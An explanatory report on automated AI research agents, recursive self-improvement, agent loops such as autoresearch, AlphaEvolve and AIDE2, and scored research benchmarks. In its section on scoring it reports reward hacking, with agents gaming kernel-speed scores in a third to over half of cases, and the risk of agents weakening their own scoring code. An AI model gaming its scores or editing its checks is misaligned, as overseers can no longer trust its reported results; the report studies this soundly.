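# Research agents as a step toward superintelligence: what autonomous AI research would involve

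## What an automated AI researcher is, and why it is seen as a step to superintelligence

An automated AI researcher is an AI system that can do AI research as well as skilled human researchers, from choosing the question to judging the result. None exists yet, but OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hopes to have one by March 2028. Besides saving labour, such a system might help to build a more able successor, which could then do the research better still. Many AI companies and forecasters regard this loop as the decisive step toward superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all cognitive tasks.

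### Models, agents and computing power

An AI model is a very large mathematical function with billions of internal numbers. Its makers adjust those numbers to fit the function to data, a process called training. A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. Engineers turn it into a research agent by running it in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, such as one to start an experiment. Ordinary software executes the command and returns the output as text, and the model then writes its next command. Over hours or days, such an agent can plan, write code, run experiments and report on them. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies its tools, memory and instructions, and sometimes helper agents.

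All of this takes computing power, or "compute". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats three kinds of compute as separate inputs. Training compute goes into the final run that produces a model. Experimental compute goes into the trial runs that show whether an idea works. Inference compute runs existing models, including the agents themselves. A company can have plenty of one kind and too little of another. For example, it could run ten thousand agents that produce many ideas, but they would have to wait to test them if chips for experiments were scarce.

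Models can also improve without more chips, through gains in algorithmic efficiency, which means using less training compute to reach a given level of capability. OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that by 2026, better algorithms had cut the training time needed to match its accuracy at predicting text by a factor of 700. Human researchers found most of those improvements, and an automated researcher would take over the job of finding more.

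### Human-level AI and superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. An "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) must exceed large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks, so programs that are superhuman in only one domain, such as the Go player AlphaGo, do not qualify.

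One proposed upper bar is the performance of tens of thousands of expert-level people, well coordinated, working for ten years on a single problem. A superintelligence would reliably beat such a group, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The imagined experts have only the technology of 2010, because people with unlimited tools could always match a superintelligence by building one and giving it the problem.

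This standard is far more demanding than some others in use. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors, compares superintelligence with the best individual human at each cognitive task, not with an entire research field. Forecasts of superintelligence can differ by years solely because they define it differently.

An automated AI researcher fits neither of DeepMind's categories neatly. It needs expert ability in one field but could be mediocre at much of what people do. Genewein and colleagues place even a system at expert level in every field between AGI and ASI. They doubt that progress would stop near the human level because operators can copy a digital system together with everything it has learned, speed it up with more compute, and pool the experience of many copies. A laboratory with one good artificial researcher can run as many copies of it as its inference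 compute allows.

### Grades of autonomy

| Grade | Work the system does | Work left to people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding assistant | Writes and edits code on request | Choosing, designing and judging the research |
| Research intern | Carries out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | Setting each task, correcting course, judging the outcome |
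| Automated AI researcher | Takes research from choosing the question to judging the result | Supervision, broad priorities, decisions to scale up or release |
| Full automation | Designs and develops its own successor | Nothing that the research depends on |

The two middle grades are OpenAI's public goals. In a livestream in October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company could plausibly have an intern-level assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI reported that it had met the first goal by its own measurements. Altman repeated the news to developers later that month, and the headline of *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him.

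In the announcement, an intern is an AI system that works on well-defined tasks under human direction. Over half of its successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the 2028 system would set its own research questions and need less supervision. Humans would still supervise it, so OpenAI's declared target stops short of full automation. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has argued that automating AI research is less difficult than keeping people involved afterwards.

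Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the same progression using an employee's career. A newcomer gets a specified job, such as repairing a broken export button. Someone more experienced gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under load, and works out the method. The most senior people decide which problems to work on. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that Claude could often find the method once a person had supplied the goal, and could match or beat skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but lagged well behind them in choosing goals. Researchers call the missing quality "research taste", meaning judgment about which problems, experiments and results are worth pursuing or trusting.

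Full automation comes in degrees. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a survey of the field's vocabulary, includes three milestones from the analyst Ajeya Cotra. At "adequacy", research would continue with difficulty if all the people left. At "parity", losing the AI systems would slow research more than losing the people. At "supremacy", removing the people would speed it up. A laboratory that had only reached adequacy could truthfully claim that it no longer needed humans, even though it would still be much better off with them.

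Some forecasters also include the number and speed of AI systems in their definitions. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, also in the survey, define full automation of a company's research as having, for every human researcher, thirty equally capable AI systems that each think thirty times as fast. Together, these systems would have nine hundred times the thinking time of the human researchers.

### The history of the idea

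The argument goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers starting with a machine whose innate intelligence matched a small lizard's. A machine to match a human baby would cost many times as much, and one to match the baby Newton only slightly more. The engineers would educate that last machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would then advance faster than ever before, and Good guessed that this would happen in 1978.

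The essay also raises difficulties that remain unresolved. Machine intelligence might have an upper limit, though Good thought this unlikely. A selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, so Good proposed letting it enlarge itself instead. An editor of the volume added that even a very good artificial intelligence might solve some scientific problems only slowly.

Good's better-known version is a single paragraph in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that would far surpass every intellectual activity of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

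The step to "could design better machines" is sound, but the explosion does not follow from it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that there may be no explosion if improvements become harder to find or if some other input slows the loop. As a hypothetical example, if each machine is 10% better at design than its predecessor but the next improvement takes 20% more work to find, each generation takes about 9% longer to arrive than the last. The machines then keep improving without an explosion.

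Twenty years after Good, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff put the loop into equations. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let *c* stand for the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with the human community counted as 1. *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys, and *R* the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Two assumptions drive the model:

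- d*c*/d*t* = *R* · *x*. The community grows with spending, and grows faster when computing is cheap.
- d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A* · *c*. The percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community.

The constant *A* is based on the historical rate at which human researchers alone doubled computing power per dollar, about once every four years. Once the artificial researchers match the human ones in number, the doubling time falls to two years. Cheaper computing buys more artificial researchers, who make computing cheaper still. In the equations, any positive spending makes *c* reach infinity at a finite date. If each year's spending would buy a tenth of the human community's capacity at the starting price, that date is about eleven years away. This is called hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the quantity that is growing, whereas in exponential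 growth the rate stays fixed.

Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally. Infinities in science usually mean that the equations have stopped being valid, so he claimed only that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold. The result depends mostly on the second equation, which assumes that a community of a given size can keep halving the price of computing at the same pace forever. It does not account for ideas getting harder to find. The loop also depends on cheaper hardware, whereas today's arguments mostly concern better algorithms, which need no new chip factories.

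The phrase "recursive self-improvement" became popular through Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who may also have coined it. His early version of the idea was a "seed AI", a program designed to understand and rewrite itself. A December 2008 blog post, which MinibearRex later summarized on the forum LessWrong, predicted that a process good at developing other processes should either stall or improve at a runaway rate when applied to itself, and that steady progress at a human pace was very unlikely.

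*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) recast the matter as a question of how much more thinking ability a system gains when it uses its thinking to become a better thinker. The paper compares this to a nuclear reactor, where the outcome depends on the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. If that number is below one, the reaction dies out. In the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, it was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes.

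Yudkowsky described three ways AI progress could go. In a "fizzle", the returns from extra thinking shrink quickly. In a "combustion", AI speeds up the economy gradually, because no single system contributes more than a small part of total progress. In an "explosion", a system quickly uses its gains to improve its own design. Yudkowsky argued for the explosion case but presented the question as an open problem.

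Companies now hope to build something more like an ordinary laboratory than a seed AI. Agents would propose changes to how models learn, test them in trial runs, and then train a successor. Each cycle uses chips, data and time, which a program editing its own code would hardly have needed in Yudkowsky's early picture.

### What "recursive self-improvement" means

By 2026 the phrase "recursive self-improvement" was common enough for OpenAI to abbreviate it to "RSI" without explanation, which led the programmer Willison (2026) to call the term the company's "new AGI". People use it to mean different things, which a research note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sorts into categories. Some people, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, use it for any feedback from AI capabilities to the improvement of AI. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make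 growth faster than exponential. Favaro and Clark at Anthropic use it to mean full autonomy, in which a system designs and develops its successor alone.

So one person can say that recursive self-improvement is already happening and another that it may never happen, and both can be right because they are using different definitions. Coding agents that write much of the code for the next coding agent meet the first definition but not the last. Cunningham and colleagues note a drawback of the broadest definition, which is that almost any technology since the dawn of humanity would meet it, because almost all have contributed to their own improvement.

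Here, recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which help in turn. This has begun, but it is not yet "full" recursive self-improvement, in which the loop needs no human. Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps getting faster with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. Full recursive self-improvement would not guarantee such acceleration, because a laboratory without people could run into diminishing returns and slow down. Nor is it required for acceleration, since a laboratory whose people still chose every project could, in principle, keep accelerating.

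### The argument in four links

The case for automated research as a step to superintelligence comes down to a chain:

1. Agents can do AI research.
2. Their research makes better AI.
3. Better AI does research faster still.
4. The outcome is general superintelligence.

Any of these can fail while the others hold.

Agents might master the engineering side of research without acquiring research taste, the judgment needed to set its direction. Anthropic concedes that today's training methods may not be able to produce this taste, but gives two reasons for thinking this matters less than it seems. First, most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while new paradigms arrive years apart. Second, if people only set direction and agents did the rest, each person would steer far more work than before. Both reasons support a large speed-up, but neither shows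 that research could proceed without people.

Agents might also do good research without improving the models much. Writing code and running experiments are only part of the work, and the slowest part limits overall progress. If agents finished nine-tenths of a project instantly, the remaining tenth would cap the speed-up at tenfold. Anthropic has already had a mild version of this problem, when agents wrote more code and human review of it became a bottleneck.

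Agents might also speed up research only once. If they doubled its pace and the resulting models were better at everything except finding the next improvement, progress would continue at the new pace without accelerating, and diminishing returns could slow it again. Sustained acceleration depends on how much each gain in capability speeds up further gains. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that this effect is still too weak to sustain acceleration, though it seems to be growing.

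Even a loop that did accelerate could produce something narrower than superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help a system optimise AI training from the broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy, which may depend less on better algorithms. An AI could become very good at making models cheaper to train and still fall short of what ten thousand physicians or diplomats could do in a decade. Failure at this or any other step in the chain would not rule out superintelligence, since Genewein and colleagues count recursive improvement as one of four routes to it, alongside larger models, new paradigms and large collectives of AI agents.

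## How AI agents carry out research

The first link in that chain is that agents can do AI research. This research involves choosing a question, planning an experiment, writing the code, keeping the chips running, interpreting the results and telling colleagues about them. An agent can be excellent at one of these jobs and poor at another.

### The tasks that make up AI research

Economists who study automation often start from O\*NET, a US government database that divides about 1,000 occupations into tasks. For AI research it is too coarse. One task it gives for the closest occupation is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which describes most of what any programmer does. A finer list comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, divided the work of a leading AI company into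 more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5:

- 0: AI adds nothing.
- 1: AI is occasionally handy, for looking something up or polishing a write-up.
- 2: AI speeds up parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything.
- 3: AI does large chunks under close direction.
- 4: AI completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves.
- 5: AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement.

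The tasks belong to six phases, which the website Envisioning lists as decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Each phase has subdivisions; "run", for example, includes monitoring training runs and fixing those that go wrong, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping finished models available to users. The ratings are subjective estimates by Epoch's researchers, who would like AI companies to replace these estimates with internal tests.

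An older study shows which phases looked hard before agents could do much. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work and asked what AI might take over. Their answers fit roughly into Epoch's phases:

| Phase | Example task | Prospects for automation, as the interviewees saw them in 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decide | Choosing a research direction | Harder, because it needs deep reasoning and new ideas |
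| Design | Planning an experiment in detail | Unclear; they disagreed about how formulaic this is |
| Build | Writing code for a prototype | Easier, and a large saving because it takes so long |
| Run | Watching a training run for faults | Easier, because it is often repetitive |
| Analyze | Interpreting whether results confirm a hypothesis | Harder, because it needs reliable reasoning in new situations |
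| Communicate | Writing a memo on the main findings | Not ranked |

The two most optimistic interviewees expected that within five years, agents would turn a researcher's plain description into working code and experiments, but it took only about two. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions. The agents did all of the engineering without human help, but their research wasn't good enough to publish. The ranking has so far been more accurate than the predicted dates.

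The number of automated tasks is a poor guide to the speed of research. Owen's interviewees spent relatively little time choosing research directions, yet the choice largely determined whether a project was worth doing. Some tasks may also disappear. Epoch gives the example of the summary memo, which agents might not need if they can pass on what they learned in other ways. And AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, which a list based on human work would miss.

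### The basic loop

A research agent works in a cycle. It reads its goal and the rules, forms a hypothesis about what might help, and edits the code to test it. It then launches a run, reads the result, and keeps or discards the change. After recording what happened, it starts again. In pseudocode, with a score that should be as low as possible:

```
read the goal, the rules and the starting code
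best_code  = starting code
best_score = run_and_score(best_code)
log        = [best_score]

while time and money remain:
    idea  = propose a change, given the goal, best_code and log
    trial = edit a copy of best_code to carry out the idea
    score = run_and_score(trial)

    if the run crashed:
        outcome = "crashed"        # the agent may try a repair
    else if score < best_score:
        best_code, best_score = trial, score
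        outcome = "kept"
    else:
        outcome = "discarded"

    add idea, score and outcome to log

report best_code and log
```

The language model is needed to propose and edit. `run_and_score` is ordinary software that someone wrote beforehand, so the agent does not have to judge its own success.

Karpathy (2026) released *autoresearch*, a working version of this loop that runs on a single graphics chip. It has three main files. The first prepares the data and contains the scoring code, and nobody edits it during a run. The second contains the model and its training procedure, and the agent may change anything in it. The third is a page of plain-text instructions, which the human edits. Every experiment trains a small language model for exactly five minutes. The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it has not trained on, so a model that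 predicts the text better gets a lower score.

Every experiment trains for the same five minutes, so an agent that doubles the size of the model has to show that the larger model is better after that time. Measuring performance in bits per byte keeps comparisons fair even if the agent changes how the model splits text into units. The agent runs about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred in a night. One drawback of the fixed time is that results from one kind of chip are a poor guide to results on another, since a faster chip fits more training into five minutes.

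The analyst Janakiram MSV named the design "the Karpathy Loop", as Fortune (2026) reported, and singled out its instructions as a good model for directing any agent. The instructions specify what the agent should do, what it must not touch, and when it should stop and report.

### Memory, helpers and reviewers

A language model works only from its context, the text it receives at each step. The simplest way to give an agent a memory is to include everything that has happened so far in its context. The context then grows with every experiment, and a longer context takes more computation to process.

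*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from the company Weco AI, compared two ways of handling this. The first version of the agent read the full history of its attempts and their output before each new one. A later version read a short summary of the starting point and recent attempts, which typically made each prompt 7 to 50 times shorter across four sets of tasks. Where money was the limit, the savings paid for more experiments. The later version also had a "failure memory". If at least 15% of its attempts had crashed, the scaffold added up to three recurring error messages to the prompt so that the model could avoid repeating the mistakes.

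Summaries leave things out, so an agent also needs full records that it or someone else can consult. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a system in which an agent picks its own question within a broad area and carries the study through to a finished paper, all on a laptop. The agent may add to its records but not alter them. It must file its plans before running the experiments that use them, list the evidence for each claim, and supply one program that regenerates every number in the paper.

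Several helpers surround that agent:

- A manager starts the session, restarts it after interruptions and passes messages along, but gives no research advice.
- A critic, running on a different model, receives the agent's five best questions without its ranking and comments on them once.
- A reviewer, running on another company's model, recomputes the draft's results from the records and writes a list of problems. The research agent then has two hours to revise.

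In all five of Fujimura's final runs, the critic's comments led the agent to change how it measured or compared things and to fix problems of interpretation. This is useful, but the critic only gives an opinion of the result, whereas the scoring program in Karpathy's loop measures it directly. A critic that is also a language model may miss the same errors as the agent, which is a good reason to use a model from a different developer.

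### Trees and populations

Karpathy's loop is greedy, meaning it always builds on the best version so far. Suppose change A slows training slightly on its own but speeds it up a lot when combined with change B. A greedy agent tries A, gets a worse score and discards it, so it is unlikely to find the combination. More elaborate systems keep some less successful attempts and return to them.

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes whole research papers and organizes its experiments in a tree. Each node is one experiment, with its plan, code, measurements and figures. At each step, the system picks several nodes, creates a new experiment from each, and runs the new experiments in parallel. If the parent experiment crashed, the system tries to fix it; otherwise, it tries to improve on it.

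A manager agent takes the tree search through four stages: getting a simple prototype working, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and removing components one at a time to see which matter. After each stage, a language model chooses the best node based on the measurements, how training went and the quality of the plots. That node becomes the root of the next tree. Another model that can read images inspects the figures and marks an experiment as faulty even if the only problem is a missing legend. The system also repeats its best experiments with different random starting points to see how much the results vary.

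People still made several important choices. They took the theme from a workshop on negative results and picked three of about forty ideas the system generated. They ran each idea several times and submitted the best manuscript from each set, one of which passed peer review. Yamada and colleagues compare this to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to send out. The comparison is fair, but deciding what is ready is a large part of research taste.

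Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced a system that evolves a population of programs, and *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes the cycle. The software draws promising programs from a database and passes them to a group of language models. A model returns edits, each consisting of a passage to find and its replacement. An evaluator runs and scores the edited program, which is then stored in the database with its score. When the database is full, the software deletes some entries based on both score and variety.

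Keeping a population of programs varied stops it from filling up with near-copies of one good program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two standard methods for doing this. In an island model, several populations evolve mostly apart, so they can settle on different approaches. The other method, MAP-Elites, sorts programs by a property such as length and keeps the best of each kind, so a short program does not have to compete with a long one.

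The evaluator can be very simple if the goal is speed. A DeepMind researcher told VentureBeat that AlphaEvolve had made a vital kernel (a small program for a calculation that chips perform constantly) 23% faster. That cut the total training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. This is a small but direct example of an AI system making the next one cheaper to build.

For other goals, designing the evaluator takes considerable work. A user of AlphaEvolve supplies a problem description, a starting program and a way to score solutions. The mathematical experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months refining their goals and scores before the system reliably produced valid solutions. They often discovered a constraint only when an early result violated it.

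### Systems that improve the agent

In all of these systems, the search procedure stays the same however long it runs. An outer loop can change the procedure by trying to improve the agent's own code.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a strict version, the Gödel machine, which would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. The system begins with one simple coding agent, with a tool for running commands and another for editing files. The agent studies the logs of its performance on a programming benchmark, proposes a new feature, and adds it to its own code. If the resulting agent runs and can still edit code, it joins an archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

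The software then chooses parents from the archive for the next round. An agent's chance of selection rises with its score and falls with the number of working offspring it already has. No agent's chance reaches zero, so an early, mediocre design can still become the ancestor of a good one. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on one benchmark, up from 20%, although the underlying language model did not change. The gains came from improvements such as better editing tools and more careful handling of long texts.

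Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent did all the rewriting. That version improved less, which suggests that the improved agents were better at making further improvements. But the researchers assume that an agent that is good at fixing software is also good at redesigning itself. This is plausible when self-improvement means editing a code repository, but less so for AI research as a whole, where much of the difficulty is in choosing and interpreting experiments.

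Weco's AIDE2, the system that Srikanth and colleagues built, tests agents on research tasks instead. Its two loops have the same form:

- Inner loop: next program = agent(earlier programs, their visible scores)
- Outer loop: next agent = outer agent(earlier agents, their grades)

In the inner loop, an agent gets a fixed budget in dollars and tries to improve a program, such as one that trains a model or solves a scheduling-type puzzle. It can draft a new approach, debug a broken one or refine a promising one. When the money runs out, it submits one program for each task. The scaffold scores that program on data the agent has never seen. If *r*ₜ is the hidden score on task *t* and there are *T* tasks, the agent's grade is the average:

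*g*(*a*) = (1/*T*) · Σ *r*ₜ

The outer loop rewrites the best agent so far and keeps the new version only if its grade is higher. Hidden scores make it harder for an agent to raise its grade by fitting its program to the test, and fixed budgets prevent it from raising its grade by spending more.

Over eight days the outer loop made 99 proposals and accepted seven, raising the best grade from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The starting agent searched greedily. Its successor chose among five drafting styles, such as "conservative" and "aggressive rewrite", favouring those that had done well or that it had rarely tried. Every five steps it also reworked its best program in a different style. Some of the accepted code had no effect, such as a rule for avoiding lucky scores that never changed which program the agent chose.

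In the main run, the engineers' own agent, on a stronger language model, proposed every rewrite, although the paper's title suggests that the improved agents did. In what they call an ignition test, Srikanth and colleagues therefore put a discovered agent in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-built one. Each agent ran three times for 50 steps, and the final grades averaged 0.780 for the discovered agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The discovered agent got close to its final grade in about half as many steps, but three runs were too few to show a real difference. So the test does not establish that better research agents are better at producing their successors, which sustained acceleration would require.

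The same idea works with Karpathy's design. In *Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026), an outer loop reads an inner loop's code and records, looks for bottlenecks, and writes new search methods for the inner loop while it runs.

| System | What it searches | What scores the attempts | What people fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| autoresearch | Versions of one training program | Prediction error after five minutes of training | Data, scoring code, time limit, instructions |
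| AI Scientist-v2 | A tree of experiments | A language model that reads the measurements and plots | Theme, stages, choice of ideas and final paper |
| AlphaEvolve | A population of programs | An evaluator, usually written by the user | Problem description, starting program, evaluator |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | An archive of coding agents | Programming benchmarks | Language model, benchmarks, rules for choosing parents and keeping offspring |
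| AIDE2 | Rewrites of a research agent | Average hidden score on research tasks | Language models, tasks, budgets, outer agent, rule for accepting rewrites |

In the experiments, both self-improving systems improve only the scaffold, and the language model stays frozen. Zhang and colleagues imagine agents that also rewrite how their own models are trained, but each round of the outer loop would then take vastly more compute.

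### An example in six phases

Suppose a company asks an agent to cut the training time of a small language model, which currently takes ten minutes on one machine to reach a set accuracy. The agent has one night to work on it. Epoch's scale can describe how much of the project the agent would do, though the ratings here apply only to this example.

*Decide.* A person chose the problem, judging that training speed mattered more than, say, reliability, and that a small model was a good enough stand-in for the large ones the company sells. The agent had no part in this, so the rating is 0. It does choose what to try next, but only among ways to reduce the one number it was set to work on.

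*Design.* A person sets the target accuracy, the data and the machine, and forbids training on the test text. The agent plans each trial within those limits. It might propose a higher learning rate, meaning larger adjustments to the model at each step, and predict that the model will reach the target sooner. This division of work is collaboration, or about a 3.

*Build.* The agent edits the training code and fixes its own errors, with nobody reading the changes until morning. That is a 5.

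In the *run* step, the agent launches each trial, notices crashes and starts again. This step also rates a 5. The rating would be lower for training a large model, which involves thousands of chips and faults that never occur on one machine.

*Analyze.* A program can compare the times to determine which version was faster, but explaining the result takes a human. The higher learning rate may have worked for the reason the agent gave, or only because the old setting was badly chosen. Someone also has to find out whether the gain holds in a model a thousand times larger, where a high learning rate might make training unstable. The agent can suggest tests for this, but a person decides what evidence is enough. This step rates perhaps a 2 or 3.

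Communication scores a 4 because the agent can turn its log into a readable report, and a person checks the report and takes it to the team that trains the large models.

The loop therefore covers almost all of building and running, along with the simplest part of analysis. The human did some of the work before the agent started, by choosing the problem and writing the score.

### Why the loop needs a cheap and reliable score

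Most of an agent's ideas fail. AIDE2 kept only seven of 99 rewrites, and a loop with that success rate is useful only if trials are quick and cheap. At ten minutes a trial, the agent in the example can run 48 in eight hours. If each trial took a day, those 48 would take nearly seven weeks. When trials are quick and cheap, an agent can make up for mediocre judgment by trying almost every idea that sounds reasonable. Good judgment matters more when trials are slow or expensive, and the trials that matter most to an AI company are the most expensive.

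The score also has to be precise enough to detect the differences the agent is looking for. Training involves chance, so identical code does not always take the same time. Suppose the times in the example have a standard deviation of 10 seconds, and the agent tries 48 changes that have no effect. The fastest of them will, on average, look about 22 seconds faster than the original. A greedy loop would keep that change and record a time of 9 minutes 38 seconds. If the agent later found a change that really saves 15 seconds, its typical time would be 9 minutes 45 seconds, and the loop would probably reject it.

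Running each trial four times and averaging the results halves the noise but takes four times as much computation. Srikanth and colleagues had this problem in both loops, because an agent's search varies from run to run and so do the scores of its programs. They warn that one false acceptance can derail everything that follows.

Agents may raise even an exact score without making the improvement it stands for, which researchers call reward hacking. Srikanth and colleagues measured how often this happened when agents wrote faster kernels, a task where success looks easy to measure. The agents saw only the speed of each kernel on its own, and the researchers then put the kernels into real training programs to see how much of the gain remained. By this measure, the starting agent hacked the score in 55% of 38 cases, the final agent in 32%, and the human-built agent in 39%.

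In one AIDE2 task, the scoring script had a bug that made every test fail if a single one did. The outer loop wrote a patch that fixed it. The repair was helpful, but an agent that can repair its scoring code may also be able to weaken it. This is a good reason to keep that code out of the agent's reach, as Karpathy's design does.

Without such a score, the pseudocode's comparison step has nothing to compare. Kirgis and colleagues list parts of research that an agent cannot do by raising a score: choosing which hypotheses to consider, deciding what evidence would settle the question, and recognising when an approach has failed and it should start over. Der Spiegel (2026) warned in an article on self-improving AI that an open-ended loop might halt after its first pass if the AI could not tell whether its own work was any good. The loop could also keep running and accumulate changes made for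 poor reasons, which would be harder to notice.

Developers can fill the gap with a language model's judgment, as Yamada and colleagues did. This lets the loop continue, but the model can miss serious faults. When the researchers examined the code behind the accepted paper, they found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data.

The choice of research question is even harder to score. Fujimura's agent rates its candidate questions from 1 to 5 on qualities such as novelty and impact, but nothing outside the agent checks these ratings. The questions also depend heavily on the instructions. In one trial run, when the only guidance was to stay within computer science, 7 of the agent's 15 questions were about compression, storage and similar topics. Fujimura suspects that the agent took these from the limits on its own disk space. For the next run, the instructions dropped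 computer science, suggested problems in society, and told the agent not to take topics from its own limits, and 14 of 15 questions were about society. Other parts of the instructions also changed, so this was not a controlled experiment, but one or two sentences written by a person appear to have strongly influenced the agent's choice of topics.

A good score can also stop being useful as an agent improves. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) points out that self-improving agents usually face a fixed test. Once an agent has learned everything the test can distinguish, its progress slows or stops, even if there is much left to improve. In a conventional loop, a person has to notice this and write a harder test. The Cambridge team has proposed a method for getting past this limit.

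## Tests with an automatic score

A program that scores an agent's experiments can also be used to compare agents by their final scores, if they all start from the same code with the same budget. People can attempt the task too. Most tests of AI research ability work like this. Kirgis and colleagues note that automatic scoring is objective, repeatable and cheap to scale, but that it limits the tests to work whose success can be defined in advance as a number.

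### How a scored test works

A scored research test has four main parts:

- *Starting code*: a working program for the agent to improve.
- *A metric*: for example, training time, usually with a condition such as a minimum accuracy.
- *A budget*: a limit on time, money or computing power.
- *A human baseline*: the result that skilled people reach on the same task, and how long they need.

Testers often convert the raw result into the share of a gap that the agent closed:

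share closed = (agent's result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

The reference is often the best human result. Suppose the starting program takes ten minutes, the best human version takes six, and the agent's version takes seven. The agent has closed three-quarters of the gap.

An automatic score can mislead if the starting code is badly written, which makes large improvements easy, or if an agent that ran for a week is compared with a person who had eight hours. METR (2026) adds that a score will overstate an agent's ability if the agent already knows solutions that people found after the test's starting point, or if its developer trained it on the same problem. Outsiders often can't rule out such training, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they train on some of the best-known tasks.

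### From reproducing research to improving models

Several early benchmarks covered the more routine parts of research. In CORE-Bench, an agent receives the code and data behind a published study, gets the code running, and answers questions about the output. When the benchmark appeared in September 2024, the best agent scored about 21.5% on the hardest tasks. Clark reports in *Automating AI Research* that an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 95.5% by December 2025, and that one of the benchmark's creators declared it solved. MLE-bench consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. The best score there rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026.

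RE-Bench has seven research-engineering problems, which human experts also attempted under time limits. Agents did better than people under short time limits and worse under long ones. This pattern recurs in later tests, and it means that whether an agent beats people can depend on the time limit the testers choose.

PostTrainBench is closer to the work of an AI company. An agent receives a small "base" model, which can continue a text but has had little training in following instructions, and must improve the model's score on a particular test within a fixed time. The benchmark uses four models and seven tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, programming and medical advice. The human baseline is the finished version of each model that its developer released. Clark reports that by April 2026 the best agents averaged 25% to 28%, against 51% for the developers' versions.

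Each side had an advantage in this comparison. The developers' teams had far more time and compute, but an agent could tune its model for a single test, while the teams were building models for general use.

In MLS-Bench, agents devise and implement better methods for known machine-learning systems, and a program compares the results with those of human experts. Agents may edit only a narrow part of the code, which should make it harder to gain points by tuning everything around the method and make a high score better evidence of a good idea. Kirgis and colleagues consider it the scored benchmark closest to their study, in which researchers graded agents' attempts at questions from the researchers' own unpublished papers.

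### A 52-fold speed-up

Every time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model a program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor. The task is to make the program run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. The average speed-up has grown quickly:

| Date | Model | Average speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 2.9× |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5× |
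| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30× |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 52× |

A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4×. Anthropic concludes that Claude became superhuman at this part of research in under a year.

In a footnote, though, Anthropic warns against reading the multiple as a real-world training speed-up, because its size depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Anthropic considers the comparison between models, and with the human on the same task, more informative. Even the human comparison is limited, since four to eight hours is the time a person needs to reach 4×, not the point at which a person would run out of ideas. The results show that agents do this kind of work much faster than people, but not how far a good engineer would get in two weeks.

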